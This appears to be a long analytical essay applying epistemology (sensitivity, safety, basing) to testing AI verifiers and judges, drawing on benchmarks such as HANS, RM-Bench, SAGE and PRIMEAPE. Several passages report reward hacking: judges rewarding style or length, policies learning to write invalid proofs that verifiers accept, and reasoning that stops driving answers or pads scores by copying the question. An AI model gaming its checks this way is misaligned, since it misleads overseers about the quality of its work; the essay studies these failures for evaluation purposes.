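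Rewording can also expose a shortcut directly. If the tester rewrites long, tidy solutions as terse notes, the layout verifier starts rejecting them. Rewording the solution won't expose the difficulty verifier, because the problem stays equally hard.

The fault-finder's 50% could come from catching every slip in arithmetic and never noticing a missing case. Melchior makes a related point about checking in general. Finding out that Peter, rather than somebody else, cleaned the kitchen is a different task from finding out that he cleaned it today rather than yesterday, and a method can be good for one and useless for the other. It is best to report a verifier's sensitivity separately for each kind of error.

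### What tests of this kind have found

The approach is older than AI judges. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test for language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models scored well on the ordinary data for this task, where sentences that share most of their words usually follow from each other. HANS included pairs where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, "The lawyer thanked the clerk" doesn't imply "The clerk thanked the lawyer", but the models mostly answered that the second sentence in such pairs followed from the first.

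*RM-Bench* (2024) applied the same idea to reward models, setting small differences in substance against differences in style. *RM-R1* describes the benchmark as having 1,327 samples from chat, safety, mathematics and code. Of nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered. A model that responds to both substance and style would be expected to score near 50% on such a test, even if it isn't guessing. If the worse answer always has the more attractive style, a model that judges by style alone will always be wrong, while one that ignores style will do as well as usual. These results predate the judges that developers now train to reason before giving a verdict, so they show that the weakness was widespread in 2024, but not how common it is today.

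The most systematic use of paired edits is an audit by Xin (2026), *Where the Verifier Fails*, though it covers simpler tools than AI judges. Xin tested four programs that use fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. Developers use such programs to assign rewards to models in mathematics and to score benchmarks. Xin applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 reference answers, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Some edits preserve the answer's meaning by construction and others change it, so rejecting the first kind or accepting the second is certainly a mistake, and no one has to label the answers by hand.

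In most of their mistakes, the programs rejected equivalent answers they were supposed to handle. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such answers. For one widely used configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could get it rejected.

One meaning-changing edit changed the answer by one. Three of the programs made no mistakes on these wrong answers, and the fourth accepted 16% of them. It accepted none of the 1,081 where the true value was below 10,000 and all 206 where it was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the true value is 10,000.

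The same program returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, because it crashed or could not read them, and was right about all the others. Xin counts the missing verdicts separately. Otherwise, a program that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all. AI verifiers need the same separate count, because they may run out of space or fail to state a verdict in the required form.

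Such tests can also use wrong answers that models produce on their own. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) combines synthetic proofs, some deliberately corrupted, with proofs by language models that contain natural mistakes. Half of the proofs are correct, and a model that rejects one must also identify its first error. Including natural mistakes helps catch verifiers that recognise only the kinds of error testers think to plant. Some verifiers have even accepted answers with no content.

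### Knowledge without sensitivity

Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. One reason is that people seem to know many things by induction, from what usually happens. *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited* (Melchior, 2021) discusses an example by Jonathan Vogel. Sixty golfers are about to play a short but difficult hole called the Heartbreaker, and a man is sure that they won't all get a hole-in-one. He seems to know this, but he would have been just as sure if all sixty were going to get one.

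Ernest Sosa gives a similar case. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his building and later believes that the bag is in the basement. He would still believe this if it had snagged on the way down.

Defenders of sensitivity have two main replies. Kelly Becker accepts that such beliefs are insensitive and concludes that they aren't knowledge. Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. Kevin Wallbridge argues that Ernie's belief is sensitive after all. If the bag weren't in the basement, something would probably have gone differently earlier, and one shouldn't hold the whole past fixed when imagining that case. Melchior finds that, however one treats the past, some inductive beliefs are sensitive and others aren't, even when the evidence is equally good, which makes sensitivity a poor test of knowledge.

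Suppose a verifier accepts a solution because the policy that produced it solved the last thousand problems of this kind. The verdict is probably right and may even count as knowledge. But the verifier would also have accepted a wrong solution from that policy, and the developer could have looked up the policy's record without running a verifier.

Melchior's distinction between knowing and checking seems to be the right answer to the inductive cases. On this account, sensitivity is plausibly not necessary for knowing something, but it is necessary for checking it, because a method that would report that p is true even if p were false cannot be used to check whether p is true. So the inductive cases count against sensitivity as a theory of knowledge, but not as a requirement on verifiers, whose job is to check.

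Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, sees compelling reasons to think that adherence doesn't matter for knowledge. Poor adherence in a verifier is more a practical fault than a sign of luck. If the verifier finds a proof's decisive step in one wording but misses it in another, its first verdict can still rest on good grounds.

### Sensitivity by accident

Saul Kripke attacked the condition with a version of the fake-barn case in which the belief is sensitive but still seems lucky. Suppose all the real barns in the district are red and all the façades are green, and Henry doesn't know that colour matters. He sees a red barn. His belief that there is a barn in front of him isn't sensitive, because without the barn there might have been a green façade, which would have fooled him. But his belief that there is a *red* barn in front of him is sensitive, because a green façade would not have made him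 believe that. So by Nozick's conditions he could know that there is a red barn there without knowing that there is a barn.

Topey concludes that sensitivity is an imperfect proxy for what matters, which is responding to the features that make the belief true. Henry responds to the barn's appearance but cannot tell real barns from façades, and they just happen to differ in colour.

Planted-error tests can go wrong in the same way. A language model that plants errors may leave traces of its own phrasing in the altered solutions. A verifier that has learned to associate this phrasing with errors would reject every altered solution and appear perfectly sensitive without checking any mathematics. The same model should also reword the correct solutions as a second test, because neither test is of much use alone. If the verifier also rejects the reworded solutions, it was responding to the phrasing.

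### Proofs that could not have been invalid

In mathematics, a valid proof could not have been invalid, so there is no possible situation where it is invalid and we can ask what the verifier would have done. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Nozick accepted that the sensitivity condition doesn't apply to necessary truths and relied on adherence for them.

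On the standard account, a conditional of this kind is automatically true when its "if" clause cannot be true. Every acceptance of a valid proof is therefore sensitive, even one that depends on a coin flip. Roush's formula also fails here. It uses the probability of not believing p given that p is false, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability that p is false. For a necessary truth, the probability that p is false is zero, so the result is undefined.

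Roush's solution is to look at how a person's beliefs depend on one another. Someone who knows that q implies p will probably believe p if they believe q, and probably won't believe q if they don't believe p. One could test a verifier's grasp of an implication by asking it separately about a lemma, the step from the lemma to a theorem, and the theorem. It fails if it accepts the first two and rejects the third. Topey objects that a person's beliefs can fit this pattern for reasons unrelated to whether the implication holds.

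Melchior and Topey both keep the original question but apply it to a wider range of situations. Melchior includes impossible situations, while Topey includes those the thinker cannot yet rule out by reasoning alone. Before we check a proof, we cannot rule out that it contains a flaw, so we can sensibly ask what would happen if it did.

The problem has a simpler solution for verifiers, because the policy could have written a different proof, even though the one on the page could not have been invalid. The claim "the proof that the policy submitted is valid" could therefore have been false. *A Note on Knowing and Checking*, a reply to Melchior, suggests something similar, namely that a poor way of checking a necessary truth is one that could easily have led to a different, false belief. "Had the proof been invalid" can then mean "had the policy submitted a similar proof with a flaw in it",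 and planting an error produces such a proof.

But the flaw must be in the proof, not the theorem. In the Lean example, n + 0 = n remains true when the proof cites the wrong rule. A verifier that recognises the theorem and accepts any proof of it will accept both the correct proof and the flawed one. If the tester had changed the theorem to n + 0 = n + 1, that verifier would have rejected it and passed the test without reading the proof.

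## Safety, or whether the judge could easily have been wrong

A planted error reveals what a verifier does with a wrong proof. Someone who has only the verifier's acceptance to go on is in a different position, because they don't know whether the proof is wrong and have to decide whether to trust the verdict. A second condition from epistemology fits this position better. A belief is safe if the person who holds it could not easily have been wrong. The condition's best-known defenders state it in different ways:

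- Ernest Sosa's version is the simplest. A belief is safe if the person would not hold it, on the same basis, unless it were true.
- Timothy Williamson requires someone who knows something to avoid error in every similar case. The similar cases can include slightly different beliefs that rest on slightly different grounds.
- Duncan Pritchard allows a few exceptions. The belief must be true in all the closest situations in which the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

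Pritchard's version comes from an analysis of luck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a sniper. If the sniper's bullet misses one person by a centimetre and another by a metre, the first person is luckier, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. Russell's stopped clock fails all three versions, because looking at it slightly earlier or later would produce a false belief.

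### How safety differs from sensitivity

A sensitivity test checks whether the judge still gives a verdict in the nearest cases where that verdict is false, while a safety test checks whether the verdict is ever false in nearby cases where the judge gives it.

The two tests are not equivalent, although they sound it, because a statement about what would have happened can be true while its contrapositive is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from David Lewis in which Olga was going to a party whatever Boris did, and Boris would have gone if she had stayed away. Then "if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true, but "if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone" is false.

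A verdict can therefore be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a verifier accepts everything, but its users only give it proofs from a carefully checked textbook. It could not easily have accepted an invalid proof, because it hardly ever receives one. But it would still accept any of those proofs if someone planted an error in it.

A verdict can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example from Goldman, Mary has an unreliable thermometer that happens to show her correct temperature of 38°C. In the nearest situation in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so her actual belief is sensitive. It isn't safe, because in other close situations she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong temperature. A verifier that catches every slip in arithmetic but never detects a missing case can also give a verdict that is sensitive but not safe. If the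 most similar invalid version of a proof contains a slip in arithmetic, the verifier would reject that version, so its acceptance of the original is sensitive. But if the policy often leaves out cases, the verifier could still easily have accepted an invalid proof.

### The same verifier on two sets of proofs

A tester can measure safety as a rate too. For acceptances, it corresponds to the share of accepted proofs that are valid. (Statisticians call this share precision or positive predictive value.)

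Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. The table shows its results on 2,000 proofs, first when half are valid and then when 5% are.

| Share of valid proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Acceptances that are right | Rejections that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,050 (90.5%) | 900 of 950 (94.7%) | 92.5% |
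| 5% | 95 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | 95 of 285 (33.3%) | 1,710 of 1,715 (99.7%) | 90.3% |

The verifier rejects 90% of invalid proofs in both sets, but the share of accepted proofs that are valid falls from about nine tenths in the first set to about one third in the second. Accuracy hardly changes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this drop. Rejections become more trustworthy, because almost all the proofs the verifier rejects in the second set are invalid.

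In general, if a share v of the proofs is valid, and the verifier accepts a share a of the valid proofs and a share b of the invalid ones, then

share of acceptances that are right = va / (va + (1 − v)b)

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by a/b, which is 9.5 here. Even odds become 9.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 1 to 2. For 90% of acceptances in the second set to be right, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 0.6% of invalid proofs instead of 10%.

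The verifier stays the same and only its surroundings change, as in Goldman's barn façade case. For instance, valid proofs become rarer when developers move to harder problems, or when a policy learns to write invalid proofs that the verifier accepts.

Some philosophers would not measure safety by a percentage like this. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". He argues from ordinary speech that someone who was shot was not safe from being shot, however small the risk was beforehand. He concludes that safety means no risk in similar cases, not just a small risk. By that standard, the verifier's acceptances may be unsafe even in the first set, where about one in ten is wrong.

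Whether safety means a low probability of error or no error in any similar case matters most when many judgments must all be right. If a verifier has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each of a proof's 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of being wrong about at least one. On Williamson's account, which uses the second definition, a conclusion that rests on 100 safe steps can itself be safe. The probability of error seems more useful to developers, because no finite test can establish that a verifier avoids error in every similar case.

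### Safety and necessary truths

Like sensitivity, the simple form of safety does not rule out luck when a belief is about a truth that could not have been false. Hirvelä's *Global Safety* describes Paige, who multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces answers at random and happens to show 156. Paige could not have believed that 12 × 13 = 156 and been wrong, so her belief is safe, even though she was lucky. By the same reasoning, a verifier's acceptance of a valid proof is always safe, even if the verifier decided by flipping a coin.

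Pritchard at first limited the safety condition to truths that could have been false. Hirvelä objects that the same problem arises for these truths, and cites a case of John Greco's. Fred, who is colour-blind, believes that the frog in front of him is green. All the frogs in the region evolved to be green, so he could not easily have been wrong, even though he can't tell green from red.

The usual fix is to include other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. Paige might just as easily have read 146 off the screen, and Fred might have mistaken something red for green. The coin-flipping verifier might have accepted the next proof in the batch, which is invalid. Philosophers call this global reliability, as opposed to local reliability, which concerns a single proposition.

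Pritchard now counts every belief that a person might form on the same basis. Williamson counts only propositions "close" to the original one, but Hirvelä finds no reading of "close" that solves the problem. If "close" means true in a slightly different situation, 12 × 13 = 146 is never close, because it is false in every situation.

Developers already apply the repair whenever they test a verifier on many proofs instead of one, but the result depends on which proofs they choose.

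### Which cases count as similar

Goldman's process reliabilism faces the same difficulty, because it asks whether a reliable type of process produced a belief, and any single act of judgment belongs to many types at once. Suppose a verifier has correctly accepted a proof in number theory. Its acceptances might be right at these (invented) rates:

| Type of judgment | Acceptances that are right |
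|---|---|
| Judging any answer to a mathematical question | 92% |
| Judging proofs | 80% |
| Judging proofs in number theory | 88% |
| Judging one policy's proofs in number theory | 60% |
| Judging this exact proof | 100% |

All five descriptions fit the same acceptance, so the theory can't be used to determine how reliable the process was until someone picks one. This is the generality problem. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman demanded that reliabilists give a formula that picks out exactly one process type in every case. The same problem arises for safety, because safety depends on which cases involve "the same method".

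A narrow description of the method makes safety too easy to achieve. Hirvelä imagines Tom, who takes a thermometer at random from a box and happens to get the only one that works. Tom could not easily have been wrong if his method is "reading this thermometer", but he very easily could have been if it is "reading a thermometer from this box". Too broad a description makes safety too hard to achieve, since hardly anyone is safe from error across everything they might believe by looking.

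Williamson describes methods so narrowly that recognising a dachshund and recognising a wolf count as different methods. He doesn't offer a rule for drawing these lines, because he thinks judging whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on judging whether the person knows. Hirvelä proposes comparing only beliefs that come from the same reliable ability and belong to the same inquiry. Paige's inquiry is multiplying 12 by 13, and she could easily have ended it with a false answer.

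Neither approach tells a benchmark builder which cases count as similar. The builder can't choose cases according to which verdicts are trustworthy, because the benchmark is meant to test that. In practice the builder decides what counts as similar by choosing where the problems come from, which models write the answers and what share of the answers is correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, 90.5% of the imaginary verifier's acceptances would be right. That figure would be too high for a user who will see only one valid proof in twenty.

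*Two notions of safety* (Dutant, 2010) distinguishes closeness based on what could in fact have happened in the specific circumstances from closeness based on what could typically happen in normal ones. A public benchmark can at best represent normal circumstances, so a developer has to sample proofs from a particular training run to find out what could easily have happened in it.

The generality problem probably has no single solution for verifiers, but it is manageable. A user who knows where the verdicts will be used can choose the relevant cases, and another user may reasonably choose others. It is therefore a mistake to quote one figure as though it depended only on the verifier, since it also depends on the cases chosen.

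### Measuring stability without labels

Testing for safety normally requires labels, because the tester has to know which verdicts are wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) tried to do without labels by using SAGE, a test that measures whether a judge's verdicts agree with one another.

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge compares every pair in both orders and may declare a tie. Feng and colleagues compute two scores, both better when lower:

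- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that one would have to change to make them all fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no ranking fits.

There are two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, as when a benchmark compares models. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, as when a judge rewards a single policy or picks the best of its attempts. The table gives results for some of the 13 general-purpose models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

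| Judge | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set | Order violations, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 of 30 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 of 30 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts itself on one pair in 14 in one set and one pair in four in the other. The two sets use the same questions, so the gap depends on who wrote the answers, which makes it a measured example of the generality problem.

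The second score adds less than it appears to, because whenever swapping the answers changes a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts on that pair has to change to fit a ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, verdicts changed on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1 violations. Circular preferences contribute little, and most of the inconsistency is the kind that J1 also found by swapping the answers.

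Feng and colleagues think judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%. These drops partly support their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remains unexplained.

The specialised judges tested on the hard set included two versions of JudgeLRM, whose outcome reward ignores the content of the reasons. The 7-billion-parameter version had an instability of 64.3%, down from 81.5% in the model it started from, but the 3-billion version's instability rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. So this training doesn't reliably make verdicts more or less stable.

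SAGE repeats a question in a form that should make no difference, such as with the two answers swapped. These cases are about as close as cases can be, and a judge that contradicts itself across them must be wrong at least once, though a consistent judge may still be wrong every time. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer gets a perfect score, because swapping the answers doesn't change its verdict and its preferences always form a ranking by length. It would also pass the swap under J1's consistency reward. A judge that always prefers the worse answer gets a perfect score on SAGE too, as does one that declares every pair a tie.

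Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they call the number of order violations a lower bound on the number of errors. A judge can therefore score zero and still be inaccurate. But they also show that stability and accuracy usually go together. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between SAGE scores and error rates on two labelled benchmarks was between 0.79 and 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings.

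That correlation is useful for choosing among ordinary models, but it may not hold if developers train judges to be consistent, because a judge can become more consistent by applying a shortcut more strictly.

Feng and colleagues also report instability of 14.5% and 33.2% for human annotators, and conclude that human labels are a poor gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figures include disagreement between people. The models' figures come from the same model judging both orders.

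### Lotteries and unsafe knowledge

Philosophers have attacked safety from both sides, with safe beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge and unsafe ones that do.

Lotteries used to be an argument for safety, because safety explains why Jim, in Yamada's example, doesn't know from the odds alone that his ticket will lose. Only a few balls would have to fall differently for the ticket to win, so a situation in which it wins is close, though very improbable.

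Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, describes a lottery with ordinary odds in which a losing ticket could not easily have won. In this Intergalactic Lottery, each planet in a vast federation chooses one digit of the winning number by an enormous process that takes nearly five thousand years. One planet, for example, grows fungus on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch happens to look like a digit. A different winner would require huge changes on a great many planets. Annie's belief that her ticket has lost is therefore safe, but she bases it only on the odds and seems to know no more than a ticket holder in an ordinary lottery.

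The case is far-fetched, but it is relevant to the verifier that accepts a proof because the policy has a good record. Whether this acceptance is safe depends on how easily the policy could have made a mistake, not on anything about the verifier. So safety alone can't establish that a verdict is grounded.

Juan Comesaña's best-known counterexample, which McBride quotes in full in *Safety*, describes an unsafe belief that looks like knowledge. Andy is giving a party and has asked Judy to direct guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Michael turns up, Judy must give him the usual directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest thinks seriously about dressing as Michael, decides against it at the last moment, and gets correct directions from Judy. The guest seems to know where the party is, but could easily have believed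 the same directions and been wrong.

McBride replies that the guest's decision changes which situations are close. Once the guest has decided not to dress up, they could no longer easily arrive as Michael, so the belief is safe. If the guest had decided by flipping a coin, the belief would be unsafe, but we would also be less tempted to call it knowledge.

Sosa came to agree with the critics. In *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, Comesaña traces the change to an example in which someone sees a red surface in normal light. A joker controls the surface and the lamp, and could just as easily have shown a white surface under red light. Sosa thinks the viewer plausibly knows that the surface is red. On his later view, knowledge requires a competence that would not easily produce a false belief in conditions normal for its use. Someone can meet this requirement even if conditions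 could easily have been abnormal.

Guindon's *Luck and normative achievements* argues for a similar conclusion without such examples. A person can hold a belief for good reasons, or do the right thing for the right reasons, even if they could easily have failed to, a condition Guindon calls modal luck. Guindon argues that at least some knowledge is an achievement of the same kind, so we should expect it to be compatible with modal luck too. Guindon concedes that the analogy isn't a proof.

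Guindon also finds the usual case for safety circular. Defenders of safety say it captures what is wrong with luck because it explains why Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, but they also say Henry doesn't know because his belief could easily have been false. Intuitions can't settle the matter either. Guindon cites a study by Colaço and colleagues in which older people were less likely than younger ones to say that people in such cases have knowledge.

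These objections suggest that a verdict can deserve credit even when it is unsafe. For example, a faulty program might often cut off the second half of a proof before the verifier reads it, and the verifier might accept the shortened proofs. If a whole proof gets through and the verifier accepts it after checking every step, that verdict is grounded, even though the verifier could easily have accepted the proof after reading only half of it. A user who sees only the word "correct" can't tell whether the verifier read the whole proof, and still needs to know how often the program fails.

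### Being safe from error

Piller makes the most radical criticism in *Beware of Safety*, arguing that safe beliefs don't matter at all. Piller thinks it matters instead that people are safe from error, which they achieve by being sensitive to the relevant distinctions.

Piller thinks safety has things the wrong way round, because it starts from the belief and requires the world to match it. People who want the truth want beliefs that fit the world, whatever it is like, just as people who want comfortable shoes want shoes that fit the feet they have. Piller imagines a bridegroom who wakes up, looks at his watch and sees that it is ten to nine. His wedding is at nine. He badly wants to know the time, but he has no wish for his belief that it is ten to nine to be true, let alone true in a range of similar situations.

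A second example is closer to the problem with verifiers. Piller's brother feels insulted only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever he believes someone has insulted him, he is right, so these beliefs are safe. But he misses every subtler insult, so he is not safe from error. A verifier that accepts 50 of 1,000 valid proofs and none of 1,000 invalid ones has the same fault. All its acceptances are right, but it wrongly rejects 950 valid proofs.

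A defender of safety could answer that testing the rejections too would reveal these errors, because only 1,000 of the 1,950 rejections are right. The example shows that a tester has to examine both kinds of verdict, but it doesn't show that safety is useless.

Piller's "sensitivity" is also broader than Nozick's. It requires a person to get things right both in nearby cases where the claim is true and in nearby cases where it is false, so for a verifier it includes adherence. Piller adds that the rarer a condition is, the fewer false positives a useful test for it can produce. For example, only 5% of the proofs the imaginary verifier checks are valid, so if it wrongly accepted 5% of invalid proofs instead of 10%, exactly half of its acceptances would be right.

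Piller seems to be right about what developers should aim for when they improve a verifier, since they can change only how it treats valid and invalid proofs. But someone who receives an acceptance doesn't know whether the proof is valid. To decide how far to trust the verdict, they have to combine the verifier's two error rates with an estimate of what proportion of submitted proofs are valid.

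## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

If a judge writes a rationale, the reader can check whether its reasons are good, which isn't possible with only a verdict and two error rates. But a judge can give good reasons that didn't lead it to its verdict.

Epistemologists call the missing link the basing relation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), a belief is based on a reason if the person holds the belief for that reason. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in a course and believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally strong, but Anna's belief seems better.

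Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists four accounts of what this involves:

- On the causal account, the reason causes the belief.
- On the doxastic account, it seems to the person that the reason is a good one.
- On the dispositional account, the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.
- The fourth account looks at what the person would say if asked to defend the belief.

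A judge's rationale is evidence of the fourth kind, and Barry's case shows how weak such evidence can be. He would probably cite his exam results if asked to defend his belief. The causal and dispositional accounts are more useful to developers because they concern what would change the verdict. McCain (2012) defends a causal account based on interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Experimenters can rarely change a person's reasons in this way, but they can delete a language model's reasons and run the model again.

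### Three properties of a rationale

The claims in a rationale may be true, may support the verdict if true, and may have produced the verdict. Each of these can hold without the other two.

Suppose a shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. Four imaginary verifiers check a one-sentence solution, "The changes cancel out, so the final price is $80." The right answer is $75, and all four verifiers reject the solution.

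| Rationale | What led to the rejection | True | Supports the verdict | Produced the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution is one sentence long." | The answer repeats a number from the question | Yes | No | No |
| "The price falls to $50, then rises to $62.50." | The problem looks hard | No | Yes | No |
| "The solution uses the word 'clearly'." | Having written this sentence | No | No | Yes |
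| "The price falls to $60, then rises to $75." | This calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who reads the solution alongside the rationale can check the first two properties. The third requires an experiment on the verifier.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on models that solve problems, using two measures.

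Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For the two outcomes "this answer" and "some other answer", it is

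JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. If the model assigns its answer the same probability after a few tokens as at the end, causal importance is close to 0, and the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote its reasons.

Sufficiency measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The experimenters delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, which leaves t′. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then follows t′ to an answer, once with the question q in view and once without it:

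sufficiency = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

The score for a task is the average over many questions. Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because reasoning can leave out steps and still score 1.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, using GRPO and a reward that depended only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

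On a task that involved carrying out a list of operations on a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank from worked steps to a vague plan. A Llama model of similar size, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models didn't need written reasoning for such tasks, so they trained a second set to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This supports the explanation that the outcome reward shaped the reasoning only where reasoning helped.

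Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. But on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards therefore don't always disconnect reasoning from answers, and hard problems may keep the two connected.

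Yu and colleagues found two fixes. The first was to add a little supervised training before the usual reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, a stronger model wrote worked solutions, and the small model learned to imitate their reasoning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also ended higher with the larger sets of examples.

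The second repair added one of the measures to the reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues also scored the reasoning with any paraphrase of the question removed.

### What the two measures would mean for a judge

The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and they solved puzzles. Yu and colleagues also preferred tasks with many possible answers, whereas most judges choose between two verdicts, so the scores mean something different for judges.

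Suppose a model gives every possible answer equal probability until its last few tokens, then becomes certain of one. With a hundred possible answers, p_k is 0.01 for nearly the whole text, and causal importance is about 0.96. With two possible verdicts, p_k is 0.5 and causal importance is only about 0.31, although the model depended on its reasoning just as much. A threshold such as 0.1 is therefore harder for a judge to reach. Sufficiency is easier to reach, since a reader who guesses between two verdicts will give the same one twice half the time.

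Neither measure shows that the reasons are good. A judge might write "A is longer, and the longer answer is better" and choose A because of that sentence. Cutting the sentence would change the verdict, and any reader could infer the verdict from it, so the judge would score high on both measures while using length as a shortcut.

Causal importance can also be high because the stated reasons influenced the verdict in the wrong way. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone is so surprised to see a friend that they drop a cup of tea and scald their leg. Seeing the friend causes the person to believe that their leg hurts, but it isn't their reason for believing it. Similarly, a verifier might find a real sign error and write it down, but reject the solution only because the word "error" appears in its text, so that it would also have rejected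 the solution after writing "I found no error".

### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that a judge's reasons look worse when its verdict is wrong. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs, and in some conditions they wrote a rationale before each verdict.

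A language-inference program then classified each rationale by the verdict it implied. When the judge disagreed with the annotator, 65.8% of the rationales implied the judge's own verdict. Annotators working in English, Norwegian and Urdu also read 390 of the judges' rationales without seeing the question or the answers. When the verdict was wrong, they recovered that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%.

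This is close to a test of sufficiency, and the judges passed it while giving verdicts that counted as wrong because they disagreed with a single annotator, who may sometimes have been mistaken. So a rationale that clearly supports its verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues also compared the judges' reasons with human ones, a comparison that belongs with the experiments on preference judges.

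Writing reasons first didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. Mikhailov and colleagues scored agreement with macro-F1, which gives "A", "B" and "tie" equal weight. When judges assessed all five criteria together, asking for reasons raised the score by 1.4 points on average. But the largest gains went to three weak judges that often failed to state a usable verdict, and six of the other nine got worse. When judges took one criterion at a time, asking for reasons lowered the score by 1.5 points. These results are consistent with reasons often making little difference to the verdict, but also with reasons improving and worsening verdicts equally often.

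### Explanations written after the verdict

In some prompts the judge must state its verdict first, so the explanation that follows cannot have produced it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used this order. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and asked whether a given program met the requirement. Some prompts also asked for an explanation, with or without a corrected program.

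Asking for an explanation still changed the verdicts. On one of the three sets of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 58.5% when it also had to explain. It wrote the verdict before the explanation, so the change must have come from the request to explain rather than from the reasons it wrote. On the same set, two of the five models rejected slightly fewer correct programs when asked to explain.

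Jin and Chen then looked at faulty programs that the models had rightly rejected, and used GPT-4o to compare each explanation with the known fault. The explanations gave the right symptom, such as incorrect output, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set, but the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%.

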